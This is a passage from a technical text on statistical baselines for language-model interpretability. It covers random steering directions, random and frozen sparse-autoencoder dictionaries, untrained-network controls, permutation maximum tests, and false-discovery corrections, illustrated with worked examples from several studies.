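Steering pushes the activations away from their normal values, and a hard enough push in any direction will change the output. Steering with random directions of equal length shows how much of an effect comes from the size of the push alone. To draw a random direction, researchers sample each coordinate independently from a standard normal distribution, then scale the vector so that its length equals the steering strength.

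Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran this test on the same six prompts. The sum of their three directions has length 1.91, so a coefficient of −500 moves the activations by about 955. They compared this intervention with 50 random directions at a coefficient of −1,000. To check that the two interventions were similar in size, they measured the activations during the run. The steered vectors were about 1.5 times as long as the originals with the selected trio and 1.6 times with the random directions, and both had a cosine similarity of 0.64 with the originals. Calculating the ratio from the average length of the activation vectors would have given only 1.18.

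With eight completions per prompt and direction, the random directions produced 2,400 completions, and the detector found invented codes in six.

| What was added or removed | Completions with invented codes | Repetitive or very short | Word diversity (unsteered = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three selected features | 7 of 72 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| Five matched groups of three | 0 of 360 | 8.3% to 54.2% | 0.30 to 1.17 |
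| 50 random directions | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% | 0.65 |
| Top-ranked feature alone, at −1,000 | 1 of 90 | 4.4% | 0.65 |

The rate of flagged completions is 9.7% for the selected trio (95% confidence interval 4.8% to 18.7%) and 0.25% for the random directions (0.1% to 0.5%), and the intervals do not overlap. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen read the six flagged completions from the random directions, they found three ordinary abbreviations or remarks in brackets, two repetitive loops and one borderline case. All seven from the selected trio looked like real placeholder text.

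The intervals are probably too narrow, because 12 answers to the same prompt are not independent, and the seven cases came from only three prompts. But the difference also appears within a single prompt, the tomato soup recipe, where the counts were 4 of 12 and 2 of 400.

The experiment is weaker evidence about damage in general. The detector matches the code "Vc." with a number, or at least two capitalised codes in brackets, and these patterns closely resemble the selected trio's outputs. A detector for repetition and short answers found more damage from the random directions than from the trio (8.5% against 4.2%). The random directions also cut word diversity to 0.65 of its normal level and sometimes changed the subject of the answer. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore warn against assuming that random directions have no effect. If steering with a "deception feature" raises the rate of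 false statements from 2% to 10%, the rate under random directions could also be well above 2%, and the 10% should be compared with that rate.

Results on two other models were similar but less consistent. On Gemma-2-2B, adding three selected directions made 21 of 36 practical answers repetitive or very short, compared with 2 of 120 for five random directions of matched size. Subtracting them made no clear difference (1 of 36 against 6 of 120). On Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting three selected directions damaged 5 of 24 practical answers, while subtracting random directions damaged none of 120. Adding the selected directions damaged none of 24 by this detector, but word diversity fell to 0.42, compared with 0.94 for random directions. A comparison with random directions therefore isn't very informative unless it measures several kinds of damage, under both addition and subtraction.

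### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

A random direction doesn't go through a search, whereas the top pick is the best of thousands. A fairer opponent would be the best feature in a dictionary of the same size whose contents are partly random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built such dictionaries by fixing one part of an SAE at its random starting values and training the rest as usual. They tried three designs:

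- In the **Frozen Decoder**, the feature directions stay random, and the encoder learns when each feature should fire.
- In the **Soft-Frozen Decoder**, each direction can move during training, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
- In the **Frozen Encoder**, the weights that determine which texts activate a feature stay random, and only the firing threshold and the feature direction are learned.

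They trained these SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, with 73,728 and 131,072 features respectively. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor. They drew the random directions either uniformly or from a normal distribution with the covariance of real activations, estimated from 100,000 tokens. Directions drawn with this covariance tend to point where the activations vary, and on one Gemma layer they raised the share of variance that a Frozen Decoder explained from 43% to 57%. Sampling this way would also make a stricter baseline for steering experiments.

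Korznikov and colleagues then ran three standard tests of feature quality. For interpretability, a language model wrote a short description of each feature from the texts that activated it most, and a second model used the description to predict which of 100 other texts would activate it. For probing, they picked the feature whose average activation differed most between texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and trained a classifier on that feature alone. For causal editing, they transferred feature values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A perfect edit would change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan but leave its answer for the language spoken there as French.

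The best frozen baseline scored close to the fully trained SAE on every test: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests aren't enough to show that an SAE has found the features the model uses.

The scores come from different baselines, however, and no single design matched the trained SAE throughout. These are the results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

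| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The Frozen Decoder did well at probing and badly at editing, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder did the reverse. Across all layers, models and designs, the fully trained SAE was significantly better at probing in 21 of 30 comparisons and at editing in 20, even though each comparison had only three training runs per side. It explained significantly more variance in all 30.

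The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Its minimum cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn up to 37 degrees from its starting point. A direction that starts at a right angle to a real feature of the model can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with that feature. In Gemma-2-2B, where the activation vector has 2,304 numbers, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random direction has almost no chance of starting within 37 degrees of a given feature, but a cosine of 0.6 may be enough for an edit to work. They also tried tighter limits. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, the same direction can reach only about 0.31, and the editing score fell to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64. These drops are modest, so the small adjustments can't fully explain the scores.

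The Frozen Encoder is the best baseline for estimating what chance can achieve in probing, because its firing patterns are random apart from the threshold. Guessing would score 0.50, the Frozen Encoder scored 0.64, and the trained SAE scored 0.72. Random firing patterns therefore achieved about three fifths of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to the size of the dictionary, because with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by accident. This is the same multiple-comparisons problem that affects a top-k list. However, the random features are still computed from the activations of a trained network, which already contain information about the concept.

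On the other layer of Gemma and on Llama, the editing test barely distinguished good SAEs from bad ones. One Llama baseline failed to train. It explained none of the variance and its probes performed at chance, but it still scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing can get about half the maximum score.

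Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some frequent and others rare, with about 20 active at a time. Three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were frequent ones. If SAEs trained on real models also miss rare features, a rare behaviour may have no feature of its own, in which case the nearest substitute will rank first.

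### SAEs trained on untrained networks

These baselines all use a trained network. Replacing it with an untrained one shows how much of a result comes from the text and the network's architecture. An untrained network has learned nothing about deception or sentiment, so if a method finds equally convincing features there, how convincing they look isn't evidence of learning.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first was the model before any training. In the second, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights in that matrix. In the third, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings (the vectors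 that represent each input token) and the trained matrix that turns the final activations into predictions. Matching the variance matters because training changes the scale of the weights, and therefore the size of the activations.

They also included a control that used the trained network but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so there was no stable relation between words and activations.

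Heap and colleagues sampled 100 random features from each SAE. A language model described each feature from the texts that activated it, then used the description to tell correctly highlighted tokens from incorrectly highlighted ones. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap was wider in the smallest models, where random networks scored lower. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed activations were also often similar for trained and random networks.

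One possible reason is that language is already sparse. Any text contains only a few of the many possible words and topics. Suppose the input vector is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* lists the few active pieces and the columns of *D* are their directions. A random layer that multiplies the vector by a matrix *W* produces

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

After the random layer, the same few pieces are active but have new directions, so an SAE can recover them much as it could before. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. In experiments with small random networks, Heap and colleagues found signs that these steps may preserve the sparse structure or even strengthen it. They leave open which effect matters more in language models.

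The features did differ in how widely their activation was spread over different tokens, which Heap and colleagues measured using entropy. Entropy is zero for a feature that fires on a single token and grows as the activation spreads. It rose from layer to layer in trained models, but in random models it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way, because their features mostly fired on one or a few tokens. An untrained network can therefore produce the sort of "deception feature" that fires mainly on the word "lie". A feature that fires on many different descriptions of deceit is harder to explain that way, although entropy is only a rough measure of abstraction.

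Untrained networks are less useful for testing an attribution ranking because they predict text so badly that there is no behaviour to explain. Researchers can still compute a gradient for a deceptive completion, but a high score in such a network has little to do with deception. This baseline is better for testing claims about what a network has learned to represent than claims about which features drive its answers.

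### Explanations of random networks as a statistical failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares interpretability methods to statistical ones. An interpretability method takes a limited record of a network's activations and returns an explanation, much as a statistical method takes a sample and returns an estimate. If the method returns an equally good explanation for a network without the relevant mechanism, it has not provided evidence that the trained network has that mechanism. The paper therefore proposes repeating the analysis on many randomised networks and computing the p-value from the counting formula above, with each random network as one draw.

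The paper applies this test to linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from the activations. The baseline was 100 random versions of each network. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers were significantly better. The probes' advantage over guessing would have survived a correction for multiple comparisons because it is real, but probes on random networks have it too.

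A third experiment, which had a more positive outcome, used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. The random versions kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and the output of the random layers still explained about 38%. The trained network's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random baseline. The embeddings therefore already contained much of the location information, but the trained layers added to it.

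Researchers can isolate other parts of the network by resetting a single block of layers, using a checkpoint from early in training, or rotating the activations at one layer. A baseline is only useful if it destroys the property being tested. A rotation preserves all distances and angles between activation vectors, so an ordinary linear probe can do just as well afterwards. Rotation would therefore be a poor way to test whether a layer encodes sentiment, but a reasonable way to test whether particular feature directions are special.

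Heap and colleagues point out that an SAE on a random network may accurately describe the simple computation that the network performs, so these results are not necessarily a statistical failure. If a feature fires on the word "lie" and its description says so, the description is correct, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network has learned a concept of lying. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classifies this mistake as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim, and says that explicit baselines address much of the problem. The paper also warns that layers that fail to beat the random networks may still contain information about parts of speech, because much of that information comes with the tokens.

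### From average scores to a particular feature

These studies mostly compare averages, so their results may not apply to a researcher's top picks. Korznikov and colleagues measured interpretability on 200 random features per SAE, and Heap and colleagues on 100. If 50 features in a dictionary of 73,728 matter for some behaviour, a random sample of 200 has only about a one-in-eight chance of including at least one of them. All 50 could therefore be real and the average would look the same. Both groups accept this limit. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs on trained networks capture nothing beyond what random networks offer, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs themselves.

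The objection is a reason not to dismiss the top pick, but it isn't evidence for that feature. A clear description and fitting example texts are weak support when random networks produce them too. The evidence then has to come from the feature's effect on the behaviour, and from how that effect compares with the largest one the same search can find in a random dictionary. Neither study ranked features by attribution, so neither shows how the top-ranked features would compare with random baselines.

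A first version of this test takes very little compute with the attribution score of Dupre la Tour and Mossing. Researchers can rotate the whole dictionary at random, which keeps the angles between its features, and recompute every score from stored gradients and activations without running the model again. They can then compare the best score in the original dictionary with the best scores from, say, 100 rotated ones.

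Passing this test is necessary but not very impressive. Take one token in a model with 2,304 numbers per activation vector, and suppose the gradient is roughly at right angles to the activation's deviation from its average. The best of two million random directions would score about 0.006 times the product of the two vectors' lengths. A learned direction with a cosine of just 0.1 to each vector would score 0.01 times that product. Many features with some connection to the text, including features for its topic or length, would therefore beat the rotated dictionaries. Directions with the covariance of real activations are harder to beat, and an SAE with a frozen decoder or encoder is harder still, though it has to be trained.

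A feature can also fail such a comparison and still matter. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two components each copy the input, and the output is on if either copy is on. Removing one component changes nothing because the other keeps the output on, so single ablations make both look useless. The three features in Qwen3-1.7B behaved somewhat like this. Ablating any one of them at moderate strength did not break the model's output, but ablating all three sometimes made it write placeholder codes. To detect this, researchers have to ablate the selected features together and compare the result with random sets of the same size.

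## Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole selection

Unlike the random-dictionary baseline, which replaces the features, a permutation test keeps the model, the dictionary and the prompts, and shuffles the labels that mark which completions show the behaviour. Any relation between features and shuffled labels is accidental, so the highest score from repeating the search is a sample of what chance can produce. The test doesn't require the noise to follow a bell curve or the features to be independent, two assumptions that real attribution scores violate.

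### The test step by step

1. Score every feature with the real labels, and call the largest score *T*.
2. Shuffle the labels. With two separate groups of texts, reassign the labels at random and keep the group sizes. With paired completions, toss a coin for each pair and swap *C* and *C′* if it lands heads.
3. Score every feature again with the shuffled labels, and record the largest score, $M_1$.
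4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are *B* such maxima.
5. Compute the p-value with the same counting formula as for random baselines, using the maxima as the draws:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of maxima } M_b \ge T}{B + 1}.$$

For paired attribution scores, a shuffle takes almost no compute. Swapping *C* and *C′* only reverses the sign of the difference between their scores. If $x_{ij}$ is the paired score of feature *i* on pair *j*, the shuffled average is

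$$T_i(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j\,x_{ij},$$

where each $s_j$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Researchers can compute the $x_{ij}$ once (70 million numbers for 35 pairs and two million features) and flip signs as often as they like without running the model again. With 35 pairs there are about 34 billion sign patterns, so they draw a random sample. With ten pairs there are only 1,024, and the p-value can't fall much below 0.001.

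The added 1 stands for the real labelling, which chance could also have produced. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the result is exact under certain conditions on how the shuffles are drawn. Many software packages leave the 1 out. According to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), most published p-values from permutation tests are therefore too small by about 1/*B*, and some are exactly zero. A p-value of zero would survive correction for any number of features. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, points out that a valid p-value cannot be zero in practice.

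### Why the maximum needs so few shuffles

A researcher could instead compute a separate permutation p-value for each feature and correct for the number of features. For 30,000 features, Bonferroni's correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/30,000, or 1 in 600,000. Since the smallest possible p-value with *B* shuffles is 1/(*B* + 1), a feature would need at least 599,999 shuffles to pass. For two million features, the minimum is about 40 million shuffles.

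A test on the maximum statistic can reach a p-value of 0.05 with 19 shuffles, whatever the size of the dictionary, because each shuffle repeats the search through all the features. More shuffles make the p-value more precise, and 999 are practical when each one only flips signs.

Brain-imaging researchers have long used this method. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a paper on comparing brain scans, explains why it works. A set of tests contains a false positive if and only if the largest score produced by noise alone passes the threshold. Setting the threshold so that this largest score exceeds it only 5% of the time therefore limits the familywise error rate, the chance of any false positive, to 5%.

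Researchers can use the same list of maxima to get a corrected p-value for every other feature by replacing *T* with that feature's score, as *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes.

The threshold adjusts to correlation between features. If 30,000 features are really 300 groups of exact copies, the shuffled maxima will average about 2.9 standard errors rather than 4.1, even if nobody knows about the copies in advance. In the simulations of *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011), this kind of test had 20% to 250% more power than a refined version of Bonferroni's correction. The gains were largest with many hypotheses and high correlations.

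This comparison also accounts for rare features. Useless ones that score high because of a few lucky firings turn up about as often after sign flips, so they don't stand out.

If some features are much noisier than others, however, the maxima will come from the noisy ones, and a relevant feature with little noise may never pass the threshold. Standardising the scores helps here too, as long as researchers recompute each feature's standard error in every shuffle.

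The test is also strict, so a feature that fails it may still be relevant. In the invented example with 30,000 features, the noise maximum exceeds about 4.6 in 5% of shuffles, and only about two of the 50 relevant features score that high.

### Why the prompt is the unit to shuffle

The test assumes that the labels are exchangeable, which means that if the null hypothesis is true, the data are just as likely under any rearrangement of the labels as under the original labels. Whether this holds depends on what researchers shuffle.

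Tokens from the same prompt share a topic, a style and most of their context, so a feature that is active on one token is often active on its neighbours. Shuffling the labels of single tokens breaks up these groups and makes the noise look smaller than it is. Suppose each prompt has 200 tokens and any two scores from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1. The standard error of the average is then larger than it would be for independent tokens by a factor of

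$$\sqrt{1 + (200-1)\times 0.1} \approx 4.6.$$

A useless feature whose average is one standard error above zero, a common result, would look 4.6 standard errors above zero. Researchers should therefore shuffle whole prompts, keeping each prompt's tokens and all its feature scores together.

Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, measured the size of this error in simulated health studies. Each simulated person contributed 8 to 30 stretches of sensor data, and the health outcome had no relation to any of them. A test that treated every stretch as independent gave false positives in 70% to 80% of studies, at a threshold that should have allowed 5%. Increasing the number of people from 20 to 80 did not lower this rate. Shuffling the outcomes between people and repeating the analysis gave false positive rates of 2.5% to 10%, which is compatible with 5% given only 40 to 60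 simulated studies of each size. In feature ranking, prompts correspond to the people and tokens to the stretches of data.

Brain imaging has the same difficulty because successive scans of one person resemble each other. According to *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data*, researchers who want to draw conclusions about a population should treat people, not scans, as exchangeable.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, follow this rule when they test whether changing a prompt changes the meaning of a model's answers. They sample answers to both versions of the prompt and measure how similar the answers are. Twenty answers to each version would yield 190 similarity scores within the original group and 400 between the groups, all from 40 answers. Scores that share an answer are correlated, so Rauba and colleagues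 shuffle the answers and recompute the scores.

Even prompts may be too small a unit. If a dataset has ten rewordings of each of seven questions, the seventy pairs are closer to seven independent ones, so a single coin toss should apply to all ten rewordings of a question. Seven tosses allow only 128 sign patterns.

### A test of a feature ranking

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen applied a maximum test to their 32,000 features of Qwen3-1.7B, using nearly 4,000 completions, 100 for each of 20 introspective and 20 practical prompts. In the real data, the largest difference in average activation between typical introspective answers and practical ones was 31.55. They then shuffled the completions 200 times into random groups of the original sizes. The largest difference averaged 1.43 over these shuffles, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 3.34, and never reached 31.55. The p-value is 1/201, or 0.005.

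They used raw differences for this test, although their ranking uses standardised ones, which they computed by subtracting the mean difference over all features and dividing by the standard deviation across features. The maximum standardised score was larger with random labels than with the real ones. Under random labels, the spread across features is mostly reconstruction noise and is very small, so dividing by it inflates the maximum. If the standard deviation across features were 0.40 with the real labels and 0.015 after shuffling, the maxima of 31.55 and 1.43 would become 79 and 95, and the random labels would seem to have the stronger feature. Dividing each feature's difference by its own standard error avoids this problem, because that error measures variation between prompts rather than between features.

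The top feature also differs between the two scores. The difference of 31.55 belongs to the feature ranked 15th, while the top-ranked feature has a raw difference of 11.87. The top-ranked feature would still pass, because at most about five of the 200 shuffled maxima can exceed 3.34, so its corrected p-value is at most about 0.03.

The gap between 31.55 and 1.43 is probably exaggerated, because Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen shuffled completions individually, though up to 100 of them share a prompt. If all answers to a prompt activated a feature equally, shuffling whole prompts would make chance differences about ten times as large. The result would probably still hold, since 40 prompts can be divided into two groups of 20 in 138 billion ways, and a feature that is active on every introspective prompt and no practical one would show a larger difference than nearly all of those divisions produce.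 But rejecting the hypothesis that no feature distinguishes the two groups is a modest achievement, because it would be surprising if none distinguished thoughts about consciousness from a recipe for tomato soup.

### Repeating every step that uses the labels

A common shortcut is to pick the top feature using the real labels and then shuffle the labels for that feature alone. This treats the feature as if it had been chosen in advance, so with enough shuffles, the best of 30,000 useless features would typically get a p-value of about 0.00002. Repeating the search in every shuffle gives a p-value just under 0.5, which is correct for a typical chance result.

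Alve also tested this shortcut, but with a choice between complete analysis methods instead of features. In simulated studies with no effect, the researcher tried up to eight methods and reported the best.

| Methods tried | False positives, shuffling only the chosen method | False positives, repeating the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| 8 | 24.0% | 4.0% |

Each row comes from only 25 to 30 simulated studies, so the rates are rough. Still, even with eight candidates, about a quarter of the studies produced false positives, and a dictionary contains thousands of candidates.

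Every step that uses the labels therefore has to be repeated for each shuffle. In a typical feature search, this includes discarding prompts on which the behaviour was weak, choosing the layer, computing the attribution scores, making the shortlist, ablating the features on it and deciding how many to keep. Steps that ignore the labels, such as removing features that never fire, can be done just once.

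Repeating the exact ablations takes most of the compute. Ablating 100 shortlisted features on 35 pairs takes 7,000 model runs, one for each feature and completion, and every shuffle produces a new shortlist. With 99 shuffles, the total could approach 700,000 runs. Researchers can reduce this by storing the effect of each ablation. If a feature is shortlisted again in another shuffle, they can reuse its stored effects and update only the signs.

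The number of features a procedure selects is not evidence if the procedure always selects the same number. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which describes software for analysing DNA and RNA sequences, notes that a method designed to return *K* features will also return *K* after the labels are shuffled. Similarly, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shortlists the 150 highest-scoring features in each arm of an experiment and doesn't count the fact that they all clear the threshold as a finding.

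The test can also miss every feature that matters. *SeqMaestro* checks for this by generating labels that depend on five real features and running the whole analysis on them. If the analysis can't recover those five, finding no features with the real labels is only weak evidence that none matter.

Some studies also intervene with a direction estimated from shuffled labels. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) estimates a direction in the activations for the answer option that a cue in the prompt points to, then intervenes along that direction. For the null baseline, the researchers shuffled the option labels in each training item, then estimated a direction and intervened along it in the same way. They also checked 200 shuffles per fold to make sure that the shuffled items determined a direction at least as well as the real ones. Otherwise the null direction might have had little effect simply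 because it was badly estimated.

### A search for attention heads, repeated 99 times

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, repeated an unusually long selection for each shuffle. Their prompts contained 200 symbols, either 150 Bs and 50 Cs or the reverse, and asked the model Pythia-410M to choose between the words "various" and "successful", neither of which is correct. They measured how far the number of Bs shifted the model's preference, which they call the count effect. They then searched for the attention heads responsible, which are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens.

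The search first ranks all 384 heads by attribution and keeps 192. It then intervenes on each of these separately and keeps the best 48. From those 48, it builds a set of up to 12 heads, each time adding the head that most improves the set's score. The score is higher when ablating the set removes the count effect, and when patching in the set's average outputs from the opposite kind of prompt reproduces the effect.

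For the null baseline, Li and colleagues swapped the labels "more Bs" and "fewer Bs" within each matched pair of prompts with probability one half. They did this separately for the prompts used to select heads, the prompts used to evaluate them, and the prompts that supplied the average outputs. Then they reran the whole search, from the attribution ranking to the final set. In 99 such trials, no set reached the real score of 2.69. The p-value is 0.01, the lowest that 99 trials allow. The 95% confidence interval for the chance of reaching 2.69 under the null hypothesis is zero to 3.7%.

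Li and colleagues could test only one of their four ways of ordering the symbols. In the other three, the number of Bs determines the prompt, so the 96 evaluation prompts of each kind were identical. They required at least eight different pairs and reported no p-value for these three.

The null hypothesis in this test, that the number of Bs makes no difference, is easy to reject. A set of heads can't score higher than the count effect, and random swaps remove most of that effect before the search begins. In another run of the experiment, the count effect was about 3.2. If all 96 pairs had an effect of roughly this size, swapping would typically leave an average of about 0.3, so no set of heads could come close to 2.69. The test shows that the count effect is real and that the selected heads account for much of it, but not that they matter more than other heads.

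A separate experiment provides better evidence for that. Li and colleagues chose eight heads using only symbol prompts with the answers "yes" and "no", then ablated them during a task in ordinary English. The model read 16 short reports about, for example, whether an item was open or closed, and had to say whether more reports supported one state than the other. Its accuracy was 77% without ablation. Ablating the eight heads reduced accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets with the same number of heads in the same layers. Ablating eight heads chosen on the English task itself reduced it by 15.2 points. The 8.2-point drop has no confidence interval, but selection on the English prompts can't explain it, because the search never used them.

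### Counting the choices that a researcher could have made

Searches also happen outside the code, when a researcher tries several measures or cutoffs and reports the best. *Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) estimates how much this can matter, using 192 attention heads in six layers of the language model Gemma 4 31B. The study scored how strongly each head attends to matching words in 95 English sentences. It also identified the heads whose ablation did the most damage on four tasks without language, such as copying strings of bits. Four heads were both among the most damaging to ablate and in the top 38 for matching words.

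If the two measurements were unrelated, the chance that four given heads all fall in the top 38 of 192 would be

$$\binom{38}{4}\Big/\binom{192}{4} = 0.0013.$$

But Bektursun could also have used either of two other attention measures, or a cutoff of 30 or 50 instead of 38. To allow for this, he shuffled the attention scores among the heads 10,000 times and counted a success whenever any combination of measure and cutoff worked. The p-value rose to 0.0133, ten times the original figure.

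This still leaves out the choice of which heads to name. Five heads were among the two most damaging on at least one task, but one of them ranked only 114th for matching words. A head was named only if it succeeded on both measurements, so all four named heads were bound to be in the top 38. Bektursun also reports the chance that at least four of five heads would succeed, which is 0.006 for the original measure and cutoff. The same formula gives 0.017 with the cutoff of 50, and having three measures to choose from could raise that to as much as 0.05.

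The shuffles also treat all 192 heads as interchangeable and keep the ablation results fixed. Three of the four named heads are in the same layer. If heads in that layer tend to score high on both measurements for some general reason, the overlap is less surprising than the p-value suggests, and shuffling scores only within layers would be a stricter test.

### What a rejection shows

A feature that passes the maximum test is more strongly related to the labels than the best feature found by searching through noise, at the chosen error rate. This makes luck in the choice of prompts an unlikely explanation, provided the researchers shuffled the right units and repeated every step. Alve adds that the test can't correct for decisions the researchers made while they were still developing the analysis and could see their results. Only a plan registered in advance or new data can address those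 decisions.

The test also doesn't show whether a feature tracks deception or a confound such as length. Shuffling breaks the labels' link with both, so a feature for length can pass easily. Li and colleagues have a similar problem with their eight heads. Ablating them lowers accuracy on the English task, but the heads might weigh the evidence in the reports or merely help to write "yes" or "no", and more shuffles would not show which.

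## Limiting the share of false discoveries

Researchers who plan to examine every feature on a list can usually accept a few useless ones if they know roughly how many to expect. The maximum test does not use this tolerance, and in the invented example with 30,000 features it finds only about two of the 50 relevant ones. Procedures that instead limit the share of false discoveries on the list often find more relevant features.

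### Two error rates

Suppose a procedure keeps *R* features, of which *V* are useless. The familywise error rate (FWER) is the probability that *V* is at least 1. The false discovery rate (FDR), which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced in 1995, is the expected share of useless features on the list, counted as zero if the list is empty:

$$\mathrm{FWER} = P(V \ge 1), \qquad \mathrm{FDR} = E\!\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right].$$

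A list of 100 features at an FDR of 10% contains about ten irrelevant ones, so it almost certainly contains at least one. If no feature in the dictionary is relevant, any list that isn't empty is entirely false, so the FDR equals the probability of at least one false discovery. In that case, a procedure with an FDR of 10% returns an empty list at least nine times in ten.

The FDR is an average over many repetitions of a study, so the share of false discoveries in any single list can be higher or lower. It also applies only to the whole list. Suppose 90 of the 100 features reflect the topic of the prompts and the other ten are noise. If the researchers then report only the five that seem to concern deceit, all five could be noise.

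### Four procedures

Each procedure starts from one p-value per feature, sorted from smallest to largest. Here $p_{(r)}$ is the p-value at rank *r*, and *m* is the number of features tested.

- **Bonferroni** keeps every feature with a p-value of at most α/*m*. The chance of any false positive is at most the sum of the separate chances, so the FWER is at most α, however the features depend on one another.
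- **Holm** compares the smallest p-value with α/*m*, the next with α/(*m* − 1), and so on, and stops at the first failure. It has the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never keeps fewer features.
- **Benjamini-Hochberg** finds the largest *r* for which $p_{(r)} \le \alpha r/m$ and keeps the first *r* features. It limits the FDR to α if the p-values are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence.
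- **Benjamini-Yekutieli** does the same with α divided by $H_m = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$. It limits the FDR to α under any dependence.

Benjamini-Hochberg selects the longest list of features for which the estimated share of false discoveries is at most α. If all *m* features were useless, about *mp* of them would have a p-value of *p* or less. If *r* features actually do, the estimated share of false discoveries among them is *mp*/*r*.

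In the following example with ten features, the last five have p-values above 0.2. Bonferroni and Holm limit the FWER to 5%, and the other two methods limit the FDR to 10%.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Benjamini-Yekutieli limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 2 | 0.0053 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
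| 3 | 0.0310 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 4 | 0.0340 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 5 | 0.2000 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |
| Features kept | | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the third feature even though its p-value exceeds its own limit, because the fourth passes.

A correction removes fewer findings when the results are stronger. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, ran 60 tests of whether particular prompt changes are associated with better or worse accuracy on particular kinds of task. Eleven had p-values below 0.05, and two remained significant after Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 5%. About three of the 60 tests would fall below 0.05 by chance, so the nine removed probably include some real effects. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, reports seven of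 16 tests significant before correction and six after Holm correction. The paper also notes that a nonsignificant result is not evidence of a zero effect.

*m* has to include every test the researchers could have reported. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that choosing the metric, the cutoff or the subset after seeing the data makes the effective number of tests much larger than the reported number. A researcher who tries three layers and two scores with 30,000 features each has run 180,000 tests.

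### What the corrections find in the invented example

In the invented example, the 50 relevant features have an average standardised score of 2.96 with 35 prompt pairs. The Bonferroni threshold at 5%, a p-value of 1 in 600,000, corresponds to a score of 4.65. About 4.5% of the relevant features, or 2.3 of the 50, score that high.

For Benjamini-Hochberg at 10%, the cutoff *t* is the score at which the expected number of false positives is a tenth of the number of features kept:

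$$30{,}000\,Q(t) = 0.10 \times \big[29{,}950\,Q(t) + 50\,Q(t-2.96)\big],$$

where *Q* is again the upper tail of the normal distribution. The solution is *t* = 4.05. At this cutoff, about 7 relevant features and 0.8 useless ones pass.

| Procedure | Relevant kept, 35 pairs | Useless kept, 35 pairs | Relevant kept, 70 pairs | Useless kept, 70 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni or Holm, 5% | 2 | 0.05 | 16 | 0.05 |
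| Benjamini-Hochberg, 10% | 7 | 0.8 | 35 | 4 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli, 10% | 1 | 0.01 | 22 | 0.2 |

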